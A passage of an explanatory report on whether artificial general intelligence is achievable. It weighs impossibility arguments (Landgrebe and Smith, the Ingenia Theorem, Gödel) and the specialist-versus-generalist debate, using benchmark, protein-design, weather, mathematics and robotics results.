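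People also learn from only a tiny sample of possible situations, and a changing world is as new to them as it is to machines. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the human brain can respond adequately to new situations without preparation, which is what they mean by intelligence. But they are also strict materialists, so they accept that the brain is a physical system. If it is, at least one physical system copes with a non-ergodic world without a complete mathematical model of it.

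They could answer that evolution took billions of years to produce the brain and that engineers have no comparable way to build one, but even if true, this would support the claim that AGI is impractical, not that it is impossible, as they set out to show. Their conclusion would also still allow machines that far surpass people wherever the rules are stable, as in chess and much of mathematics. Landgrebe has praised AlphaFold as an achievement "at the very apex of human culture", but noted that it does worse on proteins unlike any whose structure laboratories have already determined.

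### Do test scores refute the argument?

If general intelligence is impossible, the rising benchmark scores of general-purpose models need another explanation. Landgrebe and Smith argue that many of the benchmarks are faulty. Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real software problems in which a solution counts as correct if it passes the project's own tests. The best models scored near 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked.

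In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on that subset. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which suggests the answers were in their training data. Leading models at first scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a newer test designed to limit such contamination, although its tasks are also longer and harder.

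Landgrebe and Smith report similar problems elsewhere. When testers hid wrong options from multiple-choice questions, some commercial models could guess them, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before. On Chatbot Arena, where the public votes for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tried many versions of a model and published only the best result. These are cases of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people target it.

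This evidence justifies caution about individual scores, which can be too low as well as too high. Leaked answers raise a model's score, while some of the faulty SWE-bench tests lowered it by rejecting correct solutions. Landgrebe and Smith accept that a broken test cannot prove that an ability is absent and that models have continued to improve on tests that resist leaks.

They also predict that machines will fail tests that developers keep out of training and constantly renew, because machines will not be able to cope with sequences of text that were absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false. Chatbots answer long requests, almost all of which are sequences of words that nobody has written before. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at ARC Prize's unfamiliar games, and general-purpose models have proved theorems whose proofs were not in any training set.

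Landgrebe and Smith could fall back on a narrower prediction, that machines cannot deal with novelty outside a logic system. Success at games and formal proofs shows that a machine can find new things where the rules are fixed, but not that it could calm a frightened child or run a company through a crisis. This prediction fits the evidence better, but it gives up the general claim that machines cannot go beyond their training material. Testing it would take long trials in messy surroundings.

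### A proof that learning from people is intractable

To make the task of learning from people exact, van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data. She can draw as many samples as she likes, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. She may use any learning method that people have invented or ever will. Her task is to find a program $A$, within a size limit, for which

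$$p \ge \frac{h}{b} + \epsilon(n)$$

- $p$ is the probability that, in a randomly drawn situation, the program does something that a person might do.
- $b$ is the number of possible behaviors, and $h$ is the number of those that people might show in the situation. The fraction is therefore the success rate of random guessing.
- $n$ is the number of bits needed to describe a situation.
- $\epsilon(n)$ is a small margin, which may shrink as situations become more complex, but only slowly.

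This is a low standard. If people might show two out of ten possible behaviors in every situation, guessing succeeds 20% of the time, and Dr. Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better. She can also fail on some attempts, as long as her chance of success is not negligible. Van Rooij and colleagues' result, which they call the Ingenia Theorem, is that no method can do this in a reasonable time as situations become more complex.

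The proof links Dr. Ingenia's task to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver of that problem receives samples of inputs, each with a one-bit answer, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some small, fast program always gives the right answer, or no program of that size does meaningfully better than guessing. The solver has to determine which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, so nearly all experts expect that no fast method exists. The proof then proceeds by contradiction:

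1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method.
2. Give it the samples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, with the inputs as "situations" and the one-bit answers as "behaviors".
3. Test the resulting program on new samples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program does better than guessing, a perfect program exists. If it does not, there is very probably none.

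Dr. Ingenia's method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since no fast method can do that, she cannot have one.

### The objection to the proof

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, locates the mistake in step 2. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behavior, but the samples in a Perfect-vs-Chance problem can come from almost any source. A method could be excellent at learning from people and useless on those samples, which would remove the contradiction. The proof works if her method must succeed on every source of data that a computer could sample quickly. But then it shows only that no method can quickly learn every pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

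Guerzhoy uses ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, to illustrate the problem. Nothing in the proof depends on people, so one could replace "human behavior" with "ImageNet labels" and conclude that learning to classify the photographs is intractable. But neural networks have done this since 2012. The same proof would even rule out learning to tell whether an image is brighter or darker than average gray, a trivial task.

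Human behavior has a lot of structure. Sentences mostly follow grammar, and a person's chess moves follow the rules of chess. Learning methods have inductive biases, so they find some kinds of pattern more easily than others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet, for example, had a design suited to images. No method suits every possible pattern, but Dr. Ingenia needs only one that suits human behavior. Guerzhoy argues that van Rooij and colleagues have not ruled out such a method, without claiming that one exists.

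A defender of the theorem might reply that people can carry out any algorithm, so their behavior must include some patterns that nobody could learn from samples. The output of a good encryption program, for example, looks random to anyone without the key. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do such calculations in their heads, because their working memory is too small. If people use pen and paper, the written steps can be part of the data, which may make the pattern much easier to learn.

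Van Rooij has stressed that the proof does not allow completely arbitrary data, since a computer must be able to sample it quickly. Guerzhoy answers that countless data sources that have nothing to do with people still meet this condition. In June 2026, van Rooij and Olivia Guest repeated the conclusion in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, writing that the sun will die before machine learning produces AGI, but did not address Guerzhoy's objection. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) found the same weakness in other arguments of this kind. Even the arguments that a mathematician could state exactly were far from proof, often because a result about the hardest cases does not show how hard typical cases are.

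There is also evidence against applying the theorem to people. Choosing the next word is a human behavior, and language models predict it far better than chance in text they have never seen. Van Rooij and colleagues write that existing systems fail to meet even the low standard in their theorem, and that anyone who finds them humanlike has not tested them hard enough. Careful tests do uncover strange errors that people would not make, but a system can make such errors and still beat chance by a wide margin, which is enough to meet the theorem's standard.

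Without a repaired proof, the theorem is not a good reason to think that AGI is impractical, let alone unattainable. Even if someone repaired it, the theorem would apply only to systems that learn to behave as people do, and not to one that learns to prove theorems by trial and error against a proof checker. Van Rooij and colleagues extend their conclusion to attempts to build a mind from separately trained parts. They argue that if engineers could build and join the parts quickly, they would have a fast method for building the whole, which the theorem rules out. This extension depends on the same faulty step, so at present it is no obstacle to combining specialist models.

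### Older arguments from rules and logic

Two older arguments are also meant to show that it is impossible. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human skill depends on having a body and on a sense of what matters in a situation, which nobody can write down as explicit rules. This was a good criticism of the AI of his time, when programmers did write down rules, but a neural network can learn to recognize a face without anyone stating how. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose relied on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved, and Lucas and Penrose held that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, so the mathematician's mind cannot be such a set of rules. Critics of AI still use the argument, as in *Mind, Mechanism, and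 Materialism* (2025). The usual reply is that the mathematician can see that the statement is true only by knowing that the rules are consistent, and nobody knows that about the workings of their own mind. Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, a machine without this insight could still prove more theorems than any person has.

### Data, computing power and current methods

There are also practical doubts, which don't depend on a theorem. Language models learn from text that people have written, and the supply is limited. Van Rooij and colleagues mention the shortage of good training data as a sign that the field is approaching a limit. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Reinforcement learning partly avoids this limit because the model learns from its own attempts, but it works best on tasks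 whose results a computer can score. For work such as managing people or judging a political risk, good feedback is slow and expensive to get.

Computing power and electricity are less likely to stop progress soon. Epoch AI estimated, also in 2024, that chips and power supplies would allow training runs by 2030 that use about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's did. But nobody knows how much computation AGI requires, or whether more of it can make up for a missing idea. For example, a system that cannot retain what it learns on the job may need a new design more than a larger data center.

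Many researchers have thought that current methods lack something essential. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for a report published in March 2025, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This judgment covers only one route to AGI, so respondents may still have thought it could be built another way. They also answered before the systems of 2026 appeared, and it is unclear whether they would count the heavy use of reinforcement learning in those systems as a current approach.

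Surveys that ask for dates give little support to the idea that AGI is unattainable. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. One question was when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, if science continued without major disruption. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. Other participants estimated when machines could take over every occupation, and their combined answer was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The gap of almost 70 years suggests that the wording of the question influenced the answers at least as much as any settled view of the technology did. The LEAP panel's more recent median date was 2050.

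These forecasts are consistent with AGI being out of reach for decades, but few experts seem to think it will stay out of reach forever. A good idea can also remove a limit on data or methods. Until then, such limits would still allow almost every other kind of AI. They would slow progress most on tasks where data is scarce and results are hard to score, so models could become superhuman in mathematics or programming but remain mediocre at much else.

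### The case that human-level intelligence is already here

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics, argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that AI already has human-level general intelligence. They define this as competence across many domains, with enough depth in each. On their definition, a machine does not have to be perfect, work the way a person does or have every human ability, since no individual person has them all. Part of their evidence is a 2025 experiment in which judges who chatted by text with a person and with GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73% of the time.

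Their strongest point is that people attribute general intelligence to one another on the basis of conversation and ordinary competence, without inspecting anyone's brain. It is fair to ask why a machine should have to meet a stricter standard. One reason is that a machine can have one ability and lack another that usually accompanies it in people. GPT-5, for example, received full marks for mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories.

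Much of this disagreement is about what "general" means, which supports those who call AGI ill-defined. Chen and colleagues could accept every weakness that testers have found in a model and still consider it generally intelligent, as they would a person with serious memory loss. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem concerns whether a machine behaves as people do, so they could acknowledge all of the model's successes but deny that it is humanlike. If a machine did most jobs well but used methods no person would, it would meet Chen and colleagues' standard without refuting van Rooij and colleagues' claim.

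## Do specialised systems beat general ones?

Developers could decide not to pursue AGI even if they knew how to build it. Goldfeder and colleagues think this would be the right decision, because they expect a system that concentrates on one domain to beat one that spreads the same resources over many. In their view, the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. In November 2026, several organizations published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models on designing proteins and handling laundry, which provide some evidence on whether they are right.

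### Are people specialists?

Evolution made humans very good at the skills their ancestors needed to survive, such as walking, recognizing objects and planning, but Goldfeder and colleagues think it left them poor at almost everything else. They cite Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation in the 1980s that it was far easier to get a computer to play checkers as well as an adult than to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. Walking feels easier than chess because people inherit most of the ability to walk and almost none of the ability to play chess.

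Chess is also their main example of a human limit, since ordinary software beats even Magnus Carlsen. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun has explained that playing chess well requires searching a huge tree of possible moves, and human brains do not have enough memory to do this.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which covers every computable environment. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree. By "general" he meant that a system could in theory learn anything a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) could compute, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and large AI models both come close to this. He also found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting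 and gathering could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. A calculation supports this. A problem with 60 yes-or-no inputs has about 10¹⁸ combinations of inputs, each with its own yes-or-no answer. If the answers follow no pattern, storing them all takes about 144 million gigabytes.

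Neither standard helps much in choosing what to build. With enough time and memory and the right program, a cheap laptop could also compute anything computable, but that does not make it intelligent. Nearly all the functions that people cannot learn are patternless lists of answers that nobody would want to learn. No machine could learn more than a tiny fraction of them either. Hassabis's point about invention is stronger. Evolution did not prepare anyone to design aircraft, so some skills that evolved for other purposes must carry over to very different tasks.

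The two men may not disagree much about where AI is going. A participant in the online discussion *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* pointed out that LeCun expects machines to eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent.

### A goal based on the speed of learning

Goldfeder and colleagues' proposed goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), depends on how quickly a system can learn new skills, including useful ones that people lack. It does not require the system to have every skill at once. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that LeCun has expressed a similar idea, describing intelligence as "what you do when you don't know", a phrase he attributes to the psychologist Jean Piaget.

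They favor self-supervised learning and world models, though they do not insist on one design. In self-supervised learning, a system learns from unlabeled data by predicting some parts of it from others, as language models do when they predict the next word. A world model is an internal simulation that lets a system predict the results of its actions before it acts.

They doubt that language models are the best route, because a model that writes one word at a time can make a mistake at every step. If each step has an independent probability $e$ of a fatal error, the chance of getting through $n$ steps is

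$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With one error per thousand steps, a model would finish 1,000 steps correctly about 37% of the time and 10,000 steps about 0.005% of the time. But this calculation assumes that no error can be repaired, and language models now do much of their work by running code, reading the error messages and trying again.

SAI has the same problem that Goldfeder and colleagues find in OpenAI's definition of AGI, because "any task humans can do" covers too many tasks to test. They also do not settle which tasks count as useful. And "speed" could refer to the number of examples, the hours or the computing power that a system needs. A system that learns a task from five time-consuming demonstrations needs few examples, but one that learns it from a million quick simulated attempts may need fewer hours.

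Many people would call a system that met the goal of SAI an AGI, so Goldfeder and colleagues' case for specialization depends less on that goal than on their claim that one system cannot excel at many things at once.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Their mathematical support for this claim is the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert developed in the 1990s. There are several versions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, set out a simple one for learning to answer yes-or-no questions:

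$$\frac{1}{2^m}\sum_{f} \mathrm{err}(A,f) = \frac{1}{2}$$

- $m$ is the number of possible questions.
- $f$ is one possible "world", meaning one complete set of right answers. There are $2^m$ of them, and the sum covers them all.
- $A$ is any learning algorithm. It sees the right answers to some of the questions but not all.
- $\mathrm{err}(A,f)$ is the share of the remaining questions that $A$ gets wrong if $f$ is the true world.

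In words, every learning algorithm gets exactly half of the unseen questions wrong when one averages over all possible worlds.

Suppose there are three kinds of berry, A, B and C, and each is either edible ("yes") or not ("no"). That makes eight possible worlds. A learner finds out about A and B and has to predict C. One rule predicts that C is like B, and another predicts the opposite.

| A | B | C | Rule: C is like B | Rule: C is unlike B |
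|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| yes | yes | no | wrong | right |
| yes | no | yes | wrong | right |
| yes | no | no | right | wrong |
| no | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| no | yes | no | wrong | right |
| no | no | yes | wrong | right |
| no | no | no | right | wrong |

Each rule is right in four of the eight worlds, and no other rule would do better. Once the learner has seen A and B, two worlds remain possible. They differ only in C, so any prediction about C is right in just one of them.

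Wolpert proved similar results for optimization, the search for the best of many options. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) gives the example of a program that looks for low points by always moving downhill. Over all possible landscapes, this program and one that always moves uphill beat each other equally often.

Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that an algorithm outperforms others by fitting its target problem, and that specialists therefore have the advantage. The first claim is correct. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) illustrates it with a graph in which a general-purpose learner has a low, wide curve and specialists have tall, narrow ones. All the curves have the same area underneath, so a learner that does better on some problems must do worse on others.

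But the theorem allows a learner to do well on every task people care about, provided it does terribly on patternless tasks that never occur. The theorem also applies to specialists. If every possible assignment of shapes to proteins were equally likely, the known proteins would give no information about the rest, and AlphaFold could not have learned to predict them. It works because real proteins obey physics and share an evolutionary history. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer a specialist unless someone shows that useful tasks have too little in common for one learner to do well on them all.

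### What real tasks have in common

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that useful tasks have a lot in common because the data they produce is mostly simple. The paper measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data, which Legg and Hutter also use in their formula. Almost all random data is complex. The chance that a random string of bits can be compressed by 20 bits or more is at most about one in 500,000. Real data is usually easy to compress, so the real world is very different from most of the worlds that the No Free Lunch theorem averages over.

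They also tested whether neural networks suit simple data in general or only the kind their designers had in mind. They converted tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and ad clicks into images, with each row becoming an image and each column a pixel. Neighboring pixels had no meaningful relationship, but a small network of a type designed for photographs still learned to predict the right labels.

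In another experiment, GPT-3 assigned far lower probabilities to number sequences generated by longer formulas, and this bias toward simple sequences was stronger in larger versions of the model. Even a language model with random, untrained parameters assigned higher probabilities to simpler sequences.

Wolpert would not accept that this refutes his theorem. He points out that showing the real world is not uniformly random does not, by itself, show which algorithm suits it. That also requires an assumption about the problems that will come up. He is right, but every learner needs such an assumption, and Goldblum and colleagues offer evidence for theirs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that giving all worlds equal weight amounts to assuming that learning is impossible.

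Igel and Toussaint make a similar point about optimization in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. In its sharpest form, the no-free-lunch theorem applies to a set of equally likely problems only if shuffling the scores among the options always produces another problem in the set. Practical problems rarely meet this condition. For example, nearby points on a map of real hills have similar heights, and shuffling the heights would remove that similarity.

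Goldblum and colleagues show that one kind of learner can handle many tasks, but not that one trained model can, because they trained the image network separately on each table. Similarly, DeepMind's AlphaZero used the same fairly general learning method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but its developers trained a separate specialist network for each game.

### Positive and negative transfer

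Whether one trained model can hold many skills depends on transfer, the effect of learning one task on performance at another. Transfer is positive when the tasks share structure, so that practice at one improves the other. It is negative when the tasks together need more capacity than the model has, or when they require opposing changes to its parameters. Goldfeder and colleagues expect negative transfer to limit generalist models.

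A toy example shows why either a specialised or a general system can do better. Suppose the goal is to estimate one number for each of two tasks. The right values are 1 and 1.1, and every training example is the right value plus random noise with a variance of 1. Each specialist averages only its own task's examples. A generalist can store only one number, so it averages all the examples and uses the result for both tasks. The table gives the expected squared error on each task.

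| Training examples per task | Two specialists | One generalist |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 4,000 | 0.00025 | 0.0026 |

In this example, sharing data between tasks helps only when data is scarce. With four examples each, noise causes most of the error, and the generalist's error is roughly half the specialists' because it has twice as much data. With 4,000 examples each, noise causes very little error, but the difference between the tasks makes the generalist's error about ten times the specialists'.

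The generalist loses only because it can store just one number. A larger model could learn both what the tasks have in common and how they differ. Something like this happened in the 2023 Open X-Embodiment project, in which Google DeepMind and its partners pooled data from 22 kinds of robot. In laboratories with little data of their own, a model trained on the pooled data succeeded about 50% more often than the laboratories' own methods. Where data was plentiful, the same model did no better than one trained on a single kind of robot, but a much larger model trained on the pooled data beat both.

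Many large language models manage competition between tasks with a design called mixture of experts. Parts of the network are divided into separate blocks, or "experts". For each piece of text, a small router scores the experts, sends the text to one or a few of them, and combines the results. Mixtral, which the French company Mistral AI released in 2023, uses two of eight experts in each of these parts. It has about 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion for each piece of text.

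Goldfeder and colleagues see developers' use of routing as an admission that specialization works. But routing is partly a way to save money, since it lets a model have more parameters without using them all at once. The experts are also not specialists in the usual sense. They learn together as parts of one model, and when Mistral's researchers checked which experts handled which text, they found no obvious division by subject, with biology and philosophy papers going to much the same experts.

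Routing also makes their prediction hard to test. They write that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry will not match a protein specialist unless it "internally recovers specialization". If a general-purpose model matched the specialist, they could answer that it must have specialized internally. The prediction is more useful without that exception, as a claim about systems that people train and use as one model.

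### Proteins and weather

The early evidence favours specialised systems. Deep Blue and AlphaGo beat the best human players when no general-purpose program could play either game well. In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold in a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. AlphaFold's typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was about one ångström, roughly the width of an atom, while the next best team's was almost three times as large. DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

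Specialised systems still lead in predicting protein structure. OpenAI tested its GPT-6 models on 14 kinds of protein task in 2026, and predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence was one of their weak points, according to the Japanese news site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026). OpenAI also used specialised structure predictors to choose which of its models' designs to test in the laboratory.

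Weather forecasting offers similar but less direct evidence. In 2023 DeepMind's GraphCast beat the main system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 90% of 1,380 measures, and it produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip. In 2025 the centre began running its own machine-learning model alongside its older system. The older system only simulates the physics of the atmosphere, so these results show one specialised system beating another. Specialised systems very probably beat general-purpose models too, because a language model isn't trained to predict tomorrow's measurements of the whole atmosphere from today's, and would do best to run a specialised system.

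### From specialist to general-purpose Olympiad solvers

In mathematics, the lead between specialised and general systems changed quickly. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for the best high school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 Google DeepMind entered two specialised systems. AlphaGeometry 2 worked on geometry, and AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. AlphaProof learned by reinforcement learning from the proofs that passed. Together the systems solved four problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days, while students have nine hours over two days.

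At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a version of Google's general-purpose Gemini model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. An experimental general-purpose model from OpenAI got the same score.

Specialised systems were still improving. The startup Harmonic also solved five of the 2025 problems, using a system that wrote proofs in Lean, which a computer could check without a human grader. The two kinds of system also overlapped somewhat. AlphaProof had used a version of Gemini to translate practice problems into Lean, and Google gave the 2025 Gemini model good solutions and general advice on Olympiad problems. The 2025 results are still evidence against the prediction that one model cannot both hold a conversation and match a dedicated mathematics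 program. General-purpose models have since gone well beyond the Olympiad, as GPT-6 Astra's results on research-level problems show.

Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case for general systems. Proofs and numerical answers can be checked, so reinforcement learning works well, and a model that can already read mathematics starts with much of what it needs.

### Protein design

Designing a protein is a different problem from predicting the shape of an existing one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code. In one experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional structures of small proteins meant to attach to five targets in the body. Specialist models then supplied sequences of amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) and helped choose the best candidates. The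 protein company Onava made and tested those candidates.

Of OpenAI's 322 protein designs, 35 (10.9%) attached to their target. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) compares this with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialist design model from 2023. The two teams ran different tests, and success depends heavily on the target. Eighteen of OpenAI's 35 successes were for a single target, and only one was for the hardest. BindCraft, a specialist method built on AlphaFold, had success rates from 10% to 100% across different targets in 2025.

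OpenAI's models did better when they redesigned parts of existing proteins. They redesigned the loops that six nanobodies (small antibodies) use to bind their target, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound to it. In another test, 179 of 272 redesigned antibody fragments could still bind.

Computer tests allow more direct comparisons with specialists:

| Task | General-purpose model | Specialist model |
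|---|---|---|
| Design a protein around a given fragment | 43.7% (unreleased OpenAI model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Design a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% (OpenAI) | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Predict how a small molecule attaches to a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

On the first task, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, and only the stronger internal model beat RFdiffusion. As oaoage notes, the models may have memorized some of the test material. The comparisons also leave out some strong specialised systems. They use DiffDock-L for predicting how small molecules attach to proteins, but it is not the best specialist at this task. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, did far better than an earlier version of DiffDock.

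A general-purpose model has outperformed some specialised protein systems but has not replaced them. It still relied on specialised systems to finish and filter the designs that went to the laboratory, so the 10.9% success rate belongs to the combined system. A protein that attaches to its target is only an early step toward a drug, which also has to be stable, safe and effective.

### Robots

Moravec's paradox suggests that general-purpose models should do worst at physical tasks. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a head camera. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts, after which it could keep only the notes and code it had written. Testers then scored it on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and objects.

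GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 full successes in 100 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 43. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts across all the models, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

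Except for walking, this is roughly what Moravec would have expected. The models were good at tasks that required working out an answer and pressing or sliding something, and poor at handling awkward or soft objects. Tests on real robots suggest that this weakness may not last. The robotics company XDOF had models control a two-armed robot in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 量子位, reports that the average success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. GPT-6.2 Astra tied a knot in a rope. It also spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in all 143 valid attempts.

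Language models have also overtaken models built for robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many robot tests into one ranking, and in November 2026 language models held the first two places. Three months earlier, the leaders were much closer to the models built for robots.

Playground suspects that this lead comes from companies training their newest models specifically on robots, though public results cannot confirm it. The models control robots by writing code, so their skill with robots should follow their skill at coding, and for most models it does. But GPT-6.2 Astra's odds of outscoring a rival on a robot test are about nine times what its coding results predict. If Playground is right, a general-purpose model won by adding a specialty to its broad training, without giving up its other abilities.

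The dedicated robot models in the ranking include π0, which its developers designed for many tasks and several kinds of robot, starting from a model pretrained on images and text. The ranking therefore also doesn't compare a generalist with a laundry specialist. A robot trained only to fold shirts might still beat every model in the ranking at that task.

### What each kind costs

A specialised system is usually much cheaper to run than a general one. GraphCast has about 37 million parameters and AlphaFold 2 about 93 million, while large language models have many billions. A specialised system also does not have to reason in words before it acts. Playground found that the best language model completed only one in ten of the hardest tasks in one set of real-robot tests, and that each completed task took about 30 minutes and $115 of computing.

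These costs could fall quickly. Playground calculates that if progress continued for a year at the pace of the previous three months, the best model would complete nine in ten of those tasks in about three minutes, for about $12 each. At the average pace of the previous two years, it would complete about a quarter of them. Three months is a short period to base a one-year forecast on, so the slower estimate deserves at least as much weight.

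Building a specialised system takes a lot of work, because someone has to choose the problem, collect the data and design the training. AlphaFold depended on more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over several decades. A general-purpose model can attempt a new task as soon as someone describes it, which matters most when the task is rare or has little data. For a fixed task that people repeat millions of times, a specialised system can save enough to justify building it, even if a general-purpose model is equally accurate.

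Part of the work of building a specialised system can be automated. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that someone could test 100 million candidate models on 20,000 examples, pick the best, and be more than 99% sure that its error on new cases would be within 3.4 percentage points of its test error. This holds only if the examples are representative of the new cases. A general-purpose model that writes code could run such a selection itself, so the cheapest way to get a specialised model may be to have a general one build it.

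## Why are AI systems superhuman at some tasks and poor at others?

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra could design proteins and use robot arms to tie a knot in a rope, but no model tested in a simulation, including Astra, could get laundry into a washing machine. Almost anyone who can design a protein can also load a washing machine. Because of uneven abilities like Astra's, some philosophers treat machine intelligence as different in kind from human intelligence. Computer scientists have mostly looked for the causes in how developers train the models.

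### Savant systems and strange intelligence

Susan Schneider calls machines with jagged profiles, including chatbots, "savant systems". Chatbots deal with many subjects, so they are not narrow like a chess program, but developers would have to make them worse at some things and better at others to match an ordinary person. The name refers to savant syndrome, in which a person with a cognitive or developmental disability has an extraordinary skill. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that many autistic people find the concept deeply problematic, partly because others have used it to stereotype them.

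Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe AI as "strange intelligence." An intelligence is familiar to the extent that it resembles ours in what it does or how it does it. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and they consider AI stranger than both because it shares no evolutionary history or bodily needs with people. They expect AI to stay strange as it improves.

They also argue that nobody can put all intelligences on a single scale without making arbitrary choices. Getting one number requires dividing everything a mind might do into types of task, weighting each type, measuring performance on each, and choosing a formula to combine the results. There are many reasonable ways to do each of these, and they produce different rankings, as the various averages did for the imaginary systems A, B and C.

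Intelligence is not a single quantity, so one absurd mistake does not prove that a machine has very little of it. Critics have argued otherwise from adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for people to notice that make an image classifier give a wildly wrong label. But Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers respond consistently to features of these images that people cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that people lack general intelligence.

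An AI system's success at one task does little to show that it can do others. For example, language models score above the human average on IQ tests, but this does not show that they have the other abilities that may accompany a high score in people.

This is a good reason not to judge a machine's intelligence from one result. But people who use a machine usually want to know how reliable it is, and strange errors matter a great deal to reliability. Pilots learn about optical illusions because an illusion can cause even an intelligent pilot to crash.

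### Do a model's scores share a common factor?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is strongest if different abilities are only weakly correlated, because a single scale then loses a lot of information. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman attributed the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests to a general factor, which he called *g*. Researchers have since looked for a similar factor in language models.

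They usually start by rescaling the scores on each benchmark to have the same average and spread. They then find the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation among models as possible. If every pair of benchmarks had the same correlation, the share it captured would be

$$\text{share} = \frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

- $K$ is the number of benchmarks.
- $r$ is the correlation between any two of them. It is 0 if their scores are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall exactly together.

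With 12 unrelated benchmarks, the share would be 8%. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed 12 benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.79, for which the formula gives about 81%. The actual share was 79.4%. The data covered 96 configurations from a July 2026 leaderboard, each a model at a particular setting.

Three earlier studies also found one dominant factor: *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). Their methods differ slightly, so small differences between the rows below mean little.

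| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
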